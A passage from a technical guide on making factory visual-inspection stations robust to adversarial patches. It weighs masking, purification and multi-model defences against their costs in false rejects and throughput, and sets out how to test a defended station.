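A simpler rule, holding the part if any masked copy looks defective, can give a factory a more useful guarantee. An attacker's patch fails if some square hides the patch but not the scratch, provided the model finds the scratch in that copy. With 36 mask positions, this takes 37 model runs, including one on the original image. The rule doesn't help if the patch covers the scratch or is so close that every square hiding the patch also hides the scratch. Each extra copy adds another chance of a false reject, so the model would need training on good parts with blank squares. Tests of this rule on inspection images are hard to find.

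Researchers usually check these guarantees on clean images whose correct labels they know, but a working station doesn't know the correct label or whether the image is clean. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the station uses the model's own answer in place of the correct label. It proves that if an image qualifies for the guarantee when clean, no patched version that fools the classifier will qualify. Its method uses up to four squares at once and can certify some attacked images, with 35.1 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet against patches 16 pixels wide. A factory may not need to certify attacked images if most good parts qualify, because it can hold the parts whose images don't.

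All these guarantees hold only for a patch of limited size. They don't cover a film over the lens, a projector that lights the whole part, or several stickers spread across it, unless the factory adds more squares.

### Purification can erase the defect

Purification tries to remove an attack by redrawing the image, usually with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. The station first adds random noise to mask the attacker's changes, and the network then removes the noise. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purifiers mostly smooth the attacker's changes and rarely restore the original image.

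In inspection, purification can erase the defect, because a network that has learned from good parts tends to redraw a scratched surface as a clean one. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, measured this effect by placing the purifier DiffPure in front of the anomaly detector CFA. The table gives AUROC in percent on MVTec AD under an attack that changes each pixel by up to 2 intensity steps. DiffPure redraws the image more heavily when it uses more noise steps.

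| Method | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CFA alone | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| DiffPure and CFA, 5 noise steps | 93.2 | 22.7 |
| DiffPure and CFA, 25 noise steps | 89.6 | 42.4 |
| DiffPure and CFA, 100 noise steps | 78.7 | 53.2 |
| DiffPure and CFA, 300 noise steps | 63.0 | 49.6 |
| AdvRAD | 93.9 | 81.1 |

Light redrawing left much of the attack in place, and heavy redrawing removed the defects along with the attack. Under attack, no setting did much better than guessing.

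AdvRAD, the team's remedy, uses this erasure to detect defects. It redraws the image and measures how much the result differs from the original. The image of a good part hardly changes, but that of a defective part changes where the network has removed the defect. Redrawing also removes the attacker's faint pattern, but the difference from the original still reveals the defect.

The method adds noise ε to the image x and removes the network's estimate of that noise in one step:

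$$x_k = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \tilde{x} = \frac{x_k - \sqrt{1-a}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_k)}{\sqrt{a}}$$

Here, a sets how much of the original image remains, ε_θ is the network's estimate, and x̃ is the redrawn image. If the estimate were perfect, x̃ would equal x. The network was trained only on good parts, so its estimate tends to be wrong around a defect. AdvRAD compares x and x̃ at four resolutions and uses the largest unusual difference as the anomaly score.

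On VisA, a dataset that includes circuit boards, AdvRAD also scored 96.3 percent on clean images and 81.3 percent under attack. On BTAD, which covers three industrial products, it scored 93.2 and 87.8 percent. On MVTec AD, its average was slightly better than that of the PatchGuard version trained on attacks of the same strength, but scores again varied widely between products. Under attack, AdvRAD scored 99.6 percent on grids and only 39.0 percent on pills, down from 94.4 percent on clean images of the same pills. As in the PatchGuard tests, the attack altered good parts as well as defective ones, so the scores don't show how many defective parts would escape detection.

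AdvRAD's random noise makes it harder to attack, because each run gives the attacker a slightly different gradient. When Cao, Lin and Chen averaged the gradient over 20 runs, AdvRAD's score on VisA fell from 81.3 to 73.9 percent. The AdvRAD tests did not include DiffHammer, which *FlowPure* (2025) names as the best current attack on diffusion-based purification. *FlowPure* also warns that researchers have often overestimated the robustness of such purification.

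The team also built a version with a mathematical guarantee that holds while the combined size of all pixel changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) stays within a set limit. At a limit of 0.2, its certified AUROC was 98.2 percent for grids but no more than 12.4 percent for bottles. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing one colour value in one pixel by 51 steps out of 255 reaches that limit, so the guarantee does not cover a sticker. AdvRAD might still flag a sticker, because a network trained only on good parts should redraw it badly. Nobody appears to have tested this with a printed pattern.

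### Comparing two models on the same image

An attack on one model may affect another differently, so disagreement between them can be a warning. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared an object detector with a segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. They count two results as matching if the labels agree and the locations overlap enough. The consistency score is

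$$C = \frac{2\,C_{det}\,C_{seg}}{C_{det}+C_{seg}}$$

where C_det is the share of the detector's objects that have a match, and C_seg is the same for the segmentation model. A low score triggers an alarm.

In a test on 1,000 road scenes, PGD attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 steps. Checking whether two models' outputs agreed separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC above 85 percent for all 30 pairs of models, and 99.9 percent for the best pairs. Chen and colleagues then designed an attack to fool both models and make their outputs agree. Images from this attack had an average consistency score of 0.52, compared with 0.91 for clean images and 0.1 or less for attacks on one model. The check still had an AUROC of 95 percent against it.

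They also printed an adversarial stop sign and drove towards it with a camera. At 25 and 20 metres, the detector missed the sign, the segmentation model found it, and the system logged an alert. They tested a single printed sign, which they had designed to fool only the detector.

The results may not apply well to inspection, because the digital attacks could succeed by causing any kind of error, including false detections. An attack is easy to catch when it makes two models detect different objects that aren't there. But someone who wants a scratched part accepted needs both models to detect nothing. The models' outputs then agree, and the consistency score can't be calculated because there are no objects to match.

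In a factory, it is safer to pair dissimilar models, as it is for separate camera views, because an attack that transfers between similar models could hide the defect from both. The station should hold the part if either model finds a defect. The road-scene alarm, by contrast, worked best with similar models, because an attack on one disrupted the other in a different way.

### A second measurement or a human look

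Every check so far uses the same photograph, so none can find a defect that the photograph doesn't show, but a different instrument can. Ghosh and colleagues describe how X-ray inspection reveals voids, cracks and misalignment in solder joints that a camera can't see, while infrared imaging shows unusual heat and ultrasound finds internal flaws. An electrical test measures whether the board works. Ordinary ink on the surface should have little effect on any of these results, although a learned model that analyzes X-ray images could have its own weaknesses.

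The second measurement has to be able to detect the defect the factory is concerned about. A cracked joint may still conduct electricity during a brief test, and an X-ray won't show a stain. For a part like the Bosch needle, whose seat has to seal, a leak test could check the seal directly, however the surface looks.

If testing every part takes too long, the factory can test all suspicious parts and a random sample of the rest, in case an attack triggers no alarm. Suppose the factory re-examines 2 percent of passed parts, and the second test always finds the defect. If n attacked parts have passed, the chance of catching at least one is

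$$1 - 0.98^{\,n}$$

Sampling has a 33 percent chance of catching at least one altered part if 20 parts are altered, and a 98 percent chance if 200 are. It therefore works well against a supplier who alters whole deliveries and poorly against someone who needs only one part to pass. Catching one altered part also gives the factory a reason to hold the rest of the delivery.

A person can notice a sticker, a patch of varnish or an odd pattern that no filter has learned to recognise. But Ghosh and colleagues describe manual inspection of circuit boards as slow and prone to mistakes, and a pattern that resembles ordinary wear could deceive a person too. The reviewer should examine the actual part under a different light, since the stored image may be exactly what the attacker prepared. It also makes sense to hide the model's classification until the reviewer has recorded their own, so that it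 doesn't influence them. If insider attacks are a concern, the software should choose both the sample and the reviewer, and whoever loads the parts should not check them.

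## Counting the cost in throughput and false rejects

With every defence described so far, a factory loses good parts, time or both. We can illustrate the size of these losses with a hypothetical line that makes 10,000 good parts a day and inspects one part per second. With one view, it rejects 0.5 percent of the good parts, or 50 a day. It also makes about 60 defective parts a day, in line with the 0.6 percent anomaly rate that *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists for a large set of Bosch production data.

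### More views, more false rejects

Suppose the factory adds five views and rejects a part if any of the six looks bad. If each view wrongly rejects a share f of good parts and the errors are independent, the share that n views reject is

$$1-(1-f)^n = 1-0.995^6 \approx 2.96\%$$

False rejects rise from 50 to about 296 a day. To keep the station's total false-reject rate at 0.5 percent, the factory would have to raise the threshold in every view so that each view rejects only about 0.08 percent of good parts.

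A higher threshold lets more defects through. Suppose that at the original threshold each view catches 95 percent of the defects visible in it and rejects 0.5 percent of good parts, and that the scores of good and defective parts follow bell curves of equal width. At the new threshold, each view catches about 86 percent, so a defect visible in only one view escapes about 14 percent of the time instead of 5. A defect visible in two views escapes about 2 percent of the time if the misses are independent. An attacker also needs to lower the average defective part's score by about a third less than before to get it accepted.

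Errors on good parts are rarely independent across views, so adding views raises the false-reject rate less than it would if they were. A drop of oil or a dim lamp can trigger several views at once, but the factory still loses only one part. The table holds each view's false-reject rate at 0.5 percent and varies the share caused by problems that trigger all six views together.

| Share of each view's false rejects with a common cause | Good parts rejected per day |
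|---|---|
| None | 296 |
| Half | 174 |
| 90 percent | 75 |
| All | 50 |

A factory can measure the false-reject rate directly by running one day's good parts through all six views and counting the rejects. A low count may mean that the views make the same mistakes on good parts, in which case they may also miss the same attack.

Small error rates per image add up quickly when a station takes many images. Krishnaraj and Chopade report that the Bosch needle station rejected 57.6 percent of good needles without its ten written rules. If the errors in its 36 images were independent, a false-alarm rate of only 2.4 percent per image would produce that result. With the rules, the station still rejected 10.9 percent of good needles, a rate that would mean almost 1,100 good parts rejected a day on the hypothetical line.

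Dividing an image into regions creates more chances for a false reject, just as adding views does. Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, describe a machine that inspects strips of five plastic vials. It takes three frames of each strip, divides every vial into four regions, and rejects the product if any region looks abnormal. Each vial therefore has 12 chances of triggering a false alarm. If errors were independent, keeping false rejects at 0.5 percent per vial would require a false alarm rate of about 0.04 percent for each region in each frame.

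### What a robust model costs in good parts

Adversarial training can cost far more good parts than extra views do. A factory can estimate the loss by converting a detector's AUROC into false rejects at a useful detection rate, but this requires an assumption about the scores. If good and defective parts again follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 95 percent of defects rejects this share of good parts:

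$$\Phi\big(1.645-\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})\big)$$

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. 95 percent of the curve lies below 1.645. The table applies the formula to clean scores from the PatchGuard tests on MVTec AD.

| Detector | Clean AUROC | Good parts rejected | Per day on this line |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1% | about 4% | about 450 |
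| PatchCore with an adversarially trained network | 92.3% | about 36% | about 3,600 |
| PatchGuard | 88.1% | about 49% | about 4,900 |

These figures illustrate the size of the loss and are not measurements. Under this assumption, giving up eleven points of AUROC for robustness raises false rejects from a nuisance to half of the line's good output.

Published false-reject rates provide a check on the formula. Baitieva and colleagues measured how many good parts each detector passes when 2 percent of defective ones escape. At that 98 percent detection rate, the formula uses 2.054 instead of 1.645. The results below are for PatchCore, in percent.

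| Dataset | AUROC | False rejects, formula | False rejects, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTAD | 95.5 | 37 | 33 |
| MPDD (metal parts) | 94.9 | 40 | 34 |
| SensumSODF (pills) | 93.2 | 48 | 55 |
| Real-IAD, 8 products | 91.4 | 55 | 61 |
| VisA | 90.3 | 59 | 44 |
| VAD | 88.0 | 65 | 84 |
| VIADUCT, 12 products | 86.5 | 69 | 50 |
| MVTec LOCO | 84.2 | 74 | 76 |

The formula is within 8 points on five datasets and off by 15 to 19 points on the other three, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Part of the error comes from averaging, since most of these datasets combine several products. For COBRA, the other adversarially trained detector, the formula gives 46 percent false rejects at 95 percent detection, but the published figure is 18.5 percent. PatchGuard's real false-reject rate could so be well below 49 percent, but even 18.5 percent would mean rejecting 1,850 good parts a day.

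The invented line is also optimistic compared with the measured results. Across eight detectors and eight datasets, the lowest false-reject rate in Baitieva and colleagues' comparison was 17 percent at 98 percent detection, without any attack. That detection requirement is strict, and a factory can improve on these results with better images or written rules. But a factory whose ordinary detector already rejects too many good parts can tolerate few additional false rejects from a defence.

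Higher-resolution images sometimes reduce false rejects. When Baitieva and colleagues doubled the width and height of the input from 256 to 512 pixels, the share of good parts that PatchCore passed rose from 41 to 60 percent on average across three datasets. For another detector, RD4AD, the share fell slightly, from 45 to 41 percent. The larger images also take longer to process because they have four times as many pixels.

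False rejects also affect the people who review them. If the line catches 57 of its 60 defective parts and rejects 50 good ones, about half of the rejects are defective. With 296 false rejects, one in six rejects is defective, and with 4,900, about one in 90. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors* warns of alarm fatigue, in which people stop trusting a system after too many false alarms. A reviewer who has just cleared 80 good parts in a row may well clear an attacked part too.

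### Fitting 24 images into one second

Six views under four lights make 24 images per part. Whether they fit into a one-second cycle depends mostly on which steps can overlap. The computer can analyse one part while the camera photographs the next. The reject gate can stand several positions further along the line, so the result can arrive a few seconds after the images are taken. Each piece of equipment only has to spend less than a second on each part.

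The budget below, in milliseconds, compares one camera that moves between six positions with six fixed cameras. It assumes 100 milliseconds for each camera movement, 10 for each exposure, including read-out, and 200 for loading and removing the part. Each 5-megabyte image takes 4 milliseconds to transfer over a 10-gigabit connection, and the model takes about 5 milliseconds to process it.

| Step | One moving camera | Six fixed cameras |
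|---|---|---|
| Loading and removing the part | 200 | 200 |
| Moving the camera | 600 | 0 |
| Exposures | 240 | 40 |
| Data transfer | 96 | 96 |
| Inference | 125 | 125 |
| Total, one step after another | 1,261 | 461 |
| Slowest stage, with transfer and inference overlapping | 1,040 | 240 |

The moving camera narrowly misses the target even with overlap, because the station can't start on the next part until the camera has finished circling the current one. Six fixed cameras can share each flash, so they need only four exposures. If a lamp that suits one camera causes glare in another, the station has to flash separately for each view. The slowest stage then takes 440 milliseconds, which is still comfortably within the target.

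Measurements from real stations suggest that movement and data transfer deserve as much attention as the model. At Bosch, turning the needle and taking the pictures used about 55 percent of the cycle, while applying the ten rules took almost no time. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reported that, in a pilot on a kitchen-appliance line, inference took 0.25 seconds per frame, but network transfer brought the total from capture to display to about 0.5 seconds. At that speed, 24 frames processed one after another would take 12 seconds.

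The vial machine has 500 milliseconds between acquisitions. Ferrari and colleagues trained their model on sequences of 16 frames, but on the machine they use only the first, eighth and last to reduce the computing load. This is sensible for ordinary defects, but it means an attacker's pattern has to work in only three views instead of 16.

The assumed 5 milliseconds per image requires a workstation graphics card and a model without heavy defences. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) timed detectors on a Jetson, a small computer that factories can mount next to the camera. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) timed masked-copy defences on an RTX A4000 workstation card, and Cao and colleagues timed AdvRAD, the detector that redraws the image, on a much older Tesla K80. The last column shows each time multiplied by 24.

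| Model | Hardware | One image | 24 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD | Jetson | 35 ms | 0.8 s |
| DINOSaur | Jetson | 92 ms | 2.2 s |
| PatchCore | Jetson | 119 ms | 2.9 s |
| AdvRAD, one denoising step | Tesla K80 | 500 ms | 12 s |
| Vision transformer, no defence | RTX A4000 | 5.2 ms | 0.13 s |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | RTX A4000 | 5.3 ms | 0.13 s |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | RTX A4000 | 80 ms | 1.9 s |
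| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | RTX A4000 | 476 ms | 11 s |

Times on different hardware are not comparable, and AdvRAD would run much faster on a modern card, but its design matters more than the card. Running the full sequence of denoising steps took 46 seconds per image and was no more accurate than the shorter version on the three products Cao and colleagues tested.

Smaller models can also reduce processing time. *Efficient Visual Anomaly Detection at the Edge* (2026) reports 345 milliseconds per image for PatchCore and 30 for a reduced version that also uses far less memory. EfficientAD is the fastest detector in the Jetson tests, but it is patented, which Baitieva and colleagues say severely limits its commercial use.

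### The price of masked copies

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole model again for every masked copy of the image. PatchCURE avoids most of this repetition by splitting the model in two. The early layers run once, and each of their features depends on only a small area of the image, so a patch can corrupt only some of them. The defence then masks groups of features instead of areas of the image and repeats only the later layers. In the fastest version, those later layers do little more than average the features and classify the result.

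The extra speed reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2 percent of the image, the fastest PatchCURE had 78.3 percent clean accuracy and 44.2 percent certified accuracy, compared with 82.5 and 61.1 percent for the most robust PatchCleanser. Splitting the model earlier gives versions with intermediate speed and accuracy. One of them processes 58 images per second, or 24 images in about 0.4 seconds, with 80.0 percent clean and 46.7 percent certified accuracy.

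The rule suggested earlier, which holds a part if any masked copy looks defective, needs 37 model runs per image with 36 mask positions. At 5.2 milliseconds per run, that takes about 0.2 seconds per image, or 4.6 seconds for all 24 images of a part. Five such graphics cards could keep up with a line that makes one part per second. That line makes 10,000 parts in less than three hours. A factory that stores its images and doesn't ship until the next day could process them on a single card in about 13 hours.

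A factory can therefore buy more computing time. False rejects are harder to get rid of, because the system checks 37 copies of each image and any of them can trigger a false alarm. If each check independently rejected 0.5 percent of good parts, the false reject rate for one image would be 17 percent. The real rate should be much lower because the copies come from the same photograph, but there are no published measurements for inspection images.

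The loss of clean accuracy varied in tests on other images. On road signs, Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser lowered the clean accuracy of a normally trained classifier from 99.2 to 96.1 percent. On ImageNette, an easy set with ten kinds of object, Lyu and colleagues' masked-copy defence lowered it only from 99.8 to 99.6 percent. The loss for a scratch detector that has to work with part of the surface blanked out is probably closer to the loss on road signs.

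The published speeds were measured on clean images, where the masked copies usually agree, so an attacked or merely unusual part takes longer. If the station sets a time limit, it should hold any part whose inspection exceeds it, because passing the part would give an attacker another way to evade inspection.

### Checking fewer parts more thoroughly

The factory can save most of these costs by giving every part a fast check and only some parts the full one. The fast check uses one view and an ordinary model. A second station takes all 24 images and runs the masked copies, and can afford a slower, cheaper moving camera. It examines three groups:

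- a random 2 percent of passed parts, or about 200 a day
- everything from suppliers the factory has reason to distrust, say 500 parts a day
- parts that scored just below the rejection threshold, say 100 a day

These 800 parts take a little over an hour to check, at about 5 seconds of computing each. If the full check wrongly rejects 3 percent of them, it adds 24 false rejects a day, for a total of about 74. Checking every part fully would produce about 296.

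When a trusted supplier's attacked parts get confidently good scores, only random sampling can send them to the full check. Suppose the full check recognises half of all attacked parts. A single attacked part then has a 50 percent chance of being caught if every part gets the full check, but only a 1 percent chance under random sampling. If the supplier attacks all 500 parts in a delivery, sampling has a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. A factory that holds each delivery until the sample results arrive can then stop all 500. If it ships parts immediately, an average of about 100 will leave before the first one is caught.

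The factory can't loosen the fast check's threshold just because a better station is available. In this design, 92 percent of parts leave after the fast check alone. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors* points out that false rejects matter more when a second inspection will catch what the first one misses, and escapes matter more when the product leaves straight after the test.

Staged checks are already in use for ordinary defects. *Topography scanning as a part of process monitoring in power cable insulation* (2026) describes a two-phase detector with adjustable settings that trade false alarms against missed defects. The detector found every defect in its test set without a false alarm, but this result is hard to generalise from because, according to the paper, real defects are difficult to collect.

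### The break-even attack rate

Whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how many attacked parts it would have to face. The number per day at which the defence just pays for itself is

$$a^{*}=\frac{F\,c_F+K-D\,c_E}{s\,c_E}$$

F is the number of extra false rejects per day, and c_F is the cost of each. K is the extra daily cost of equipment and staff. D is the number of extra ordinary defects the defence catches per day, and c_E is the cost of an escape. s is the share of attacked parts that the defence stops and the station would otherwise have passed. If a* is negative, the defence pays for itself even if there are no attacks.

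The table compares two defences: adding five views and replacing PatchCore with PatchGuard. It assumes that a false reject costs $2, that the cameras cost $100 a day, that each defence stops half of the attacked parts, and that neither catches additional ordinary defects. The views add 246 false rejects a day. PatchGuard adds about 4,460 according to the AUROC formula, but that estimate may be much too high.

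| Cost of one escape | Break-even for six views | Break-even for PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 24 attacked parts a day | 357 a day |
| $5,000 | one every 4 days | 3.6 a day |
| $500,000 | one every 14 months | one every 4 weeks |

Neither defence is worthwhile for a cheap bracket unless attacks are widespread. Extra views are justified even against rare attacks when a part's failure could injure someone or trigger a recall.

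A defense that also catches more ordinary defects can be worth its cost even if the attack rate is unknown. At $5,000 per escaped defect, six views cover their cost if they catch one additional ordinary defect every eight days, which is likely if the single camera could see only one side of the part. Better lighting also helps catch ordinary defects. Adversarial training tends to make a detector worse at finding them, so the case for it usually depends almost entirely on the attack rate.

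That rate is the least certain number in the formula. No attacks on factory inspection have been recorded, so there is no usable estimate of it. A factory can narrow the range with its own random checks, but only slowly. If n checks find no attacked parts, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n. Checking 200 parts a day for 250 working days gives 50,000 checks, so after a year with no findings, there could still be as many as 0.6 attacked parts a day, more than twice the break-even rate for six views at $5,000 per escape. Ruling out the break-even rate would take about two and a half years, or longer if the second check sometimes misses an attacked part.

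An average attack rate also describes an attacker poorly, because a supplier may behave honestly for years and then disguise defects in a whole month's deliveries after a machine breaks down. Calculating the break-even rate and comparing it with the threat model is more useful. With six views and a cost of $5,000 per escape, the break-even rate is about 60 disguised defective parts a year, and the factory has to decide whether any supplier could gain enough from disguising that many to make the effort worthwhile.

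## Testing the defended station

The break-even figures are based on the assumption that each defence stops half of the attacked parts. To find the real share, a factory has to send attacked parts through its own station and count how many pass.

### The procedure

Before anyone makes an attacked part, the factory writes down its threat model and acceptance limits. A limit might read: "With 95 percent confidence, no more than 5 percent of defective needles altered by a supplier get through, and false rejects stay within the production budget." ISO's draft standard on assessing neural networks (2025) also requires developers to set and justify thresholds in advance. A team that chooses its limit after seeing the results can nearly always find one the station meets. The factory also freezes the model, threshold, lamp settings and fusion rule until the test ends.

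The team next collects defective parts, preferably scrap from real production. They confirm each defect with a second instrument and record its type, size and position. The set should include defects only slightly over the permitted size, since a short scratch is easier to hide than a long crack. None of the parts should appear in the model's training images.

The team then runs every part, unaltered, through the station several times. Parts that pass are ordinary escapes and belong in a separate count. Someone also has to count the test parts in and out, or a few could end up in a customer's delivery.

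The team then prepares the attacked parts, along with harmless versions as controls, and runs them all through the real station at production speed, in random order and mixed with ordinary parts. The team records the score from each view and the final verdict. Anyone who does second checks shouldn't know which parts belong to the test. Finally, the team repeats the test with attackers who know the defence.

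### Why the test needs a plain sticker

A sticker can hide a scratch whatever the attacker prints on it. The results below are invented for an example in which the same 60 defective parts go through a station five times.

| Version of the part | Parts passed, of 60 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 |
| Ordinary oil or dust | 3 |
| Plain sticker | 18 |
| Sticker with a random print | 18 |
| Sticker with an adversarial pattern | 24 |

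The adversarial sticker gets 40 percent of the defective parts through inspection, but a plain sticker of the same size, material and position gets 30 percent through. The adversarial design adds only 10 points, so the escapes come mostly from covering the defect. A factory that didn't test a plain sticker might buy adversarial training when a rule that rejects any part with foreign material on it would be cheaper and stop more of these escapes.

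Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, correct for part of this problem with attack gain, which is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it. This removes errors the model would have made anyway, but it doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the covering. In the example, the attack gain is the full 40 points. To isolate the pattern's effect, the factory has to subtract the failure rate with the plain sticker instead.

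The test should also include good parts with the same stickers. If the station rejects them too, it is probably reacting to the sticker and may not have found the defect on the defective parts. Rejecting parts because they have stickers is acceptable for a product that never carries them, but it would cause constant false rejects on a product with labels.

Using the same parts for every version also makes the comparison more sensitive. ISO's draft calls such test data minimal pairs, which differ only in the condition under test. Suppose all 18 parts that passed with a plain sticker also passed with the adversarial one, and 6 more passed only with the adversarial one. If the two stickers were equally effective, a 6-to-0 split in either direction would occur about 3 percent of the time. If each sticker were tested on a separate batch of 60 parts, a gap at least as wide as 18 passes to 24 would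 occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The team should clean the parts between runs and vary the order, because glue residue could affect later results.

### Attackers who know the defence

For the last round, the factory gives a separate team the model, threshold, written rules, lamp settings and camera positions. The team designs its patterns against the complete station, averaging over every lamp setting the station might use and every view that counts towards the verdict. If the station masks or redraws images, the team has to include those steps in its design process.

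The team should develop its patterns on one set of parts and test them on another. The best of 50 patterns succeeds partly by luck, so its score on the parts used to select it will be too high.

Defences often do much worse in this round. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine defences that alter the image or adjust the model each time the model runs. The attacks were designed for each defence and used digital perturbations of small photographs, mostly with a budget of 8 steps. The table shows five of the nine defences. The first three columns give accuracy under attack in percent, and "model alone" means the same classifier without the defence.

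| Defence | Original claim | Retest | Model alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purifier with a self-supervised objective | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Purifier with a single correction step | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Purifier with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| Purifier that uses additional images | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Extra layer meant to stabilise the features | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |

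All nine defences were weaker than their original papers reported. Four of them, including the last two in the table, made an already robust model slightly worse. The percentages are for image files and don't carry over to printed patterns, but the mistakes behind them could easily happen in a factory.

In the test of the extra layer, for example, the original researchers computed attacked images against the model without the layer and then ran them through the defended version. Their attack software returned the original image whenever it failed to fool the undefended model. That model was fairly robust, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. When Croce and colleagues attacked every image properly, accuracy fell from 60.9 to 52.2 percent. The equivalent mistake at a station would be to test with a badly printed pattern that never worked. The team should therefore confirm that each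 pattern gets parts through the undefended station before crediting the defence with stopping it.

Later results are mixed. New patches fooled Bayer and colleagues' retrained person detectors, but AdvRAD and the two-model comparison by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit held up fairly well against attacks by their own designers.

### Separating light, views and training

A factory that installs controlled lighting, extra views and adversarial training together can't tell from one result which defence helped. Each defence can be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The results below are again invented, and each row covers 60 attacked parts.

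| Light control | Extra views | Adversarial training | Attacked parts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 48 |
| On | Off | Off | 36 |
| Off | On | Off | 30 |
| Off | Off | On | 36 |
| On | On | Off | 9 |
| On | Off | On | 27 |
| Off | On | On | 21 |
| On | On | On | 8 |

Adversarial training stops 12 more parts when used alone, 9 more when either light control or extra views are already in place, and only 1 more when both are. The average over the four comparisons is almost 8 parts, or 13 percentage points, which overstates the benefit for a factory that already has the other two defenses. Because training can increase false rejects, such a factory might reasonably leave it out.

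Before doing so, it should test more parts in the two rows that matter, because a difference of 1 in 60 could easily be due to chance, and the true benefit could be as large as 14 points. The average effects are more precise because they use data from every row.

Covering the combinations in the table takes only two runs per part, one under each lighting condition, provided the station photographs every view each time. The team can then apply the one-view or multi-view rule, and the ordinary or adversarially trained model, to the same stored images. Testing 60 parts therefore takes 120 runs.

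This shortcut works for a fixed set of patterns, but attackers who know the defence would design a different pattern for each combination. Reusing a pattern designed for the undefended station would make every defence look better than it is. The factory also has to adjust the threshold for each combination so that all eight reject the same share of good parts. Otherwise, a combination could appear robust because it rejects more parts, both good and bad.

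### How many parts to test

If none of n attacked parts passes, the highest true attack success rate still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 parts this is 4.9 percent, so a station with no escapes only just meets a limit of 5 percent. One escape raises the figure to 7.7 percent, and the station fails.

| Parts tested | Upper limit with no escapes | Upper limit with one escape |
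|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Comparing two versions of a station takes a different calculation. To tell attack success rates p₁ and p₂ apart, using separate parts for each version, the factory needs roughly this many parts per version:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. For rates of 30 and 10 percent, n is about 60 parts per version. For rates of 30 and 20 percent, it is about 290, so a test with only 60 will often miss a moderate improvement.

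These formulas count independent trials, and ten photographs of one part are not ten trials. The scratch, the sticker and any printing fault are the same in each photograph, so if the first one fools the model, the next nine probably will too. If the photographs of each part always agreed, 60 images of 6 parts would amount to 6 trials, and no escapes would be compatible with a true rate of 39 percent. More generally, with m images per part and a correlation of ρ between their results, N images are worth about

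$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, 60 images are worth about 11.

Testing sixty parts with one pattern measures how well the station resists that pattern, but gives little evidence about the next one an attacker might design. Testing ten independently designed patterns on six parts each would give a broader picture, but a less precise result for each one. However many parts the factory uses, the upper limit applies only to the kinds of attack in the test.

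### Results that change with the camera's position

Yuan and Zhang show how misleading a result from one camera position can be. Their AdvScene system builds a 3D model of a real scene from photographs, attaches a patch to an object in it, and renders the scene from new positions. To test the system, they printed patches for seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each object about 305 times. They compared the photographs with AdvScene's images and with images made by the usual shortcut, which reshapes a flat picture of the patch and pastes it in. An attack succeeded if an image classifier gave the label the attackers wanted. The table shows success rates in percent.

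| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
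| All | All | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

Close up and at a steep angle, the printed patches almost never worked, while the pasted ones seemed to work 60 percent of the time. Yet the pasted patches' overall average was only 6 points too high, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. AdvScene's average was almost exactly right, but beyond 3 metres it overestimated the attack's success rate by 15 to 17 points.

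A steep angle did not always protect the classifier. Between 1 and 3 metres, the patches worked best at angles over 45 degrees. The roughly 2,100 photographs show only seven objects, so they are far from independent, and different objects may dominate different rows of the results. Still, a factory shouldn't assume that a pattern will fail from a side camera just because the angle is steep.

Yuan and Zhang then used AdvScene on 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, focusing on distances where it had matched the photographs well. Patches that worked from the original viewpoint often failed outside a narrow range of positions. Accounting for 3D geometry when designing the patch widened that range. The usual adjustments for printable colours and smoothness mainly affected how the patch looked.

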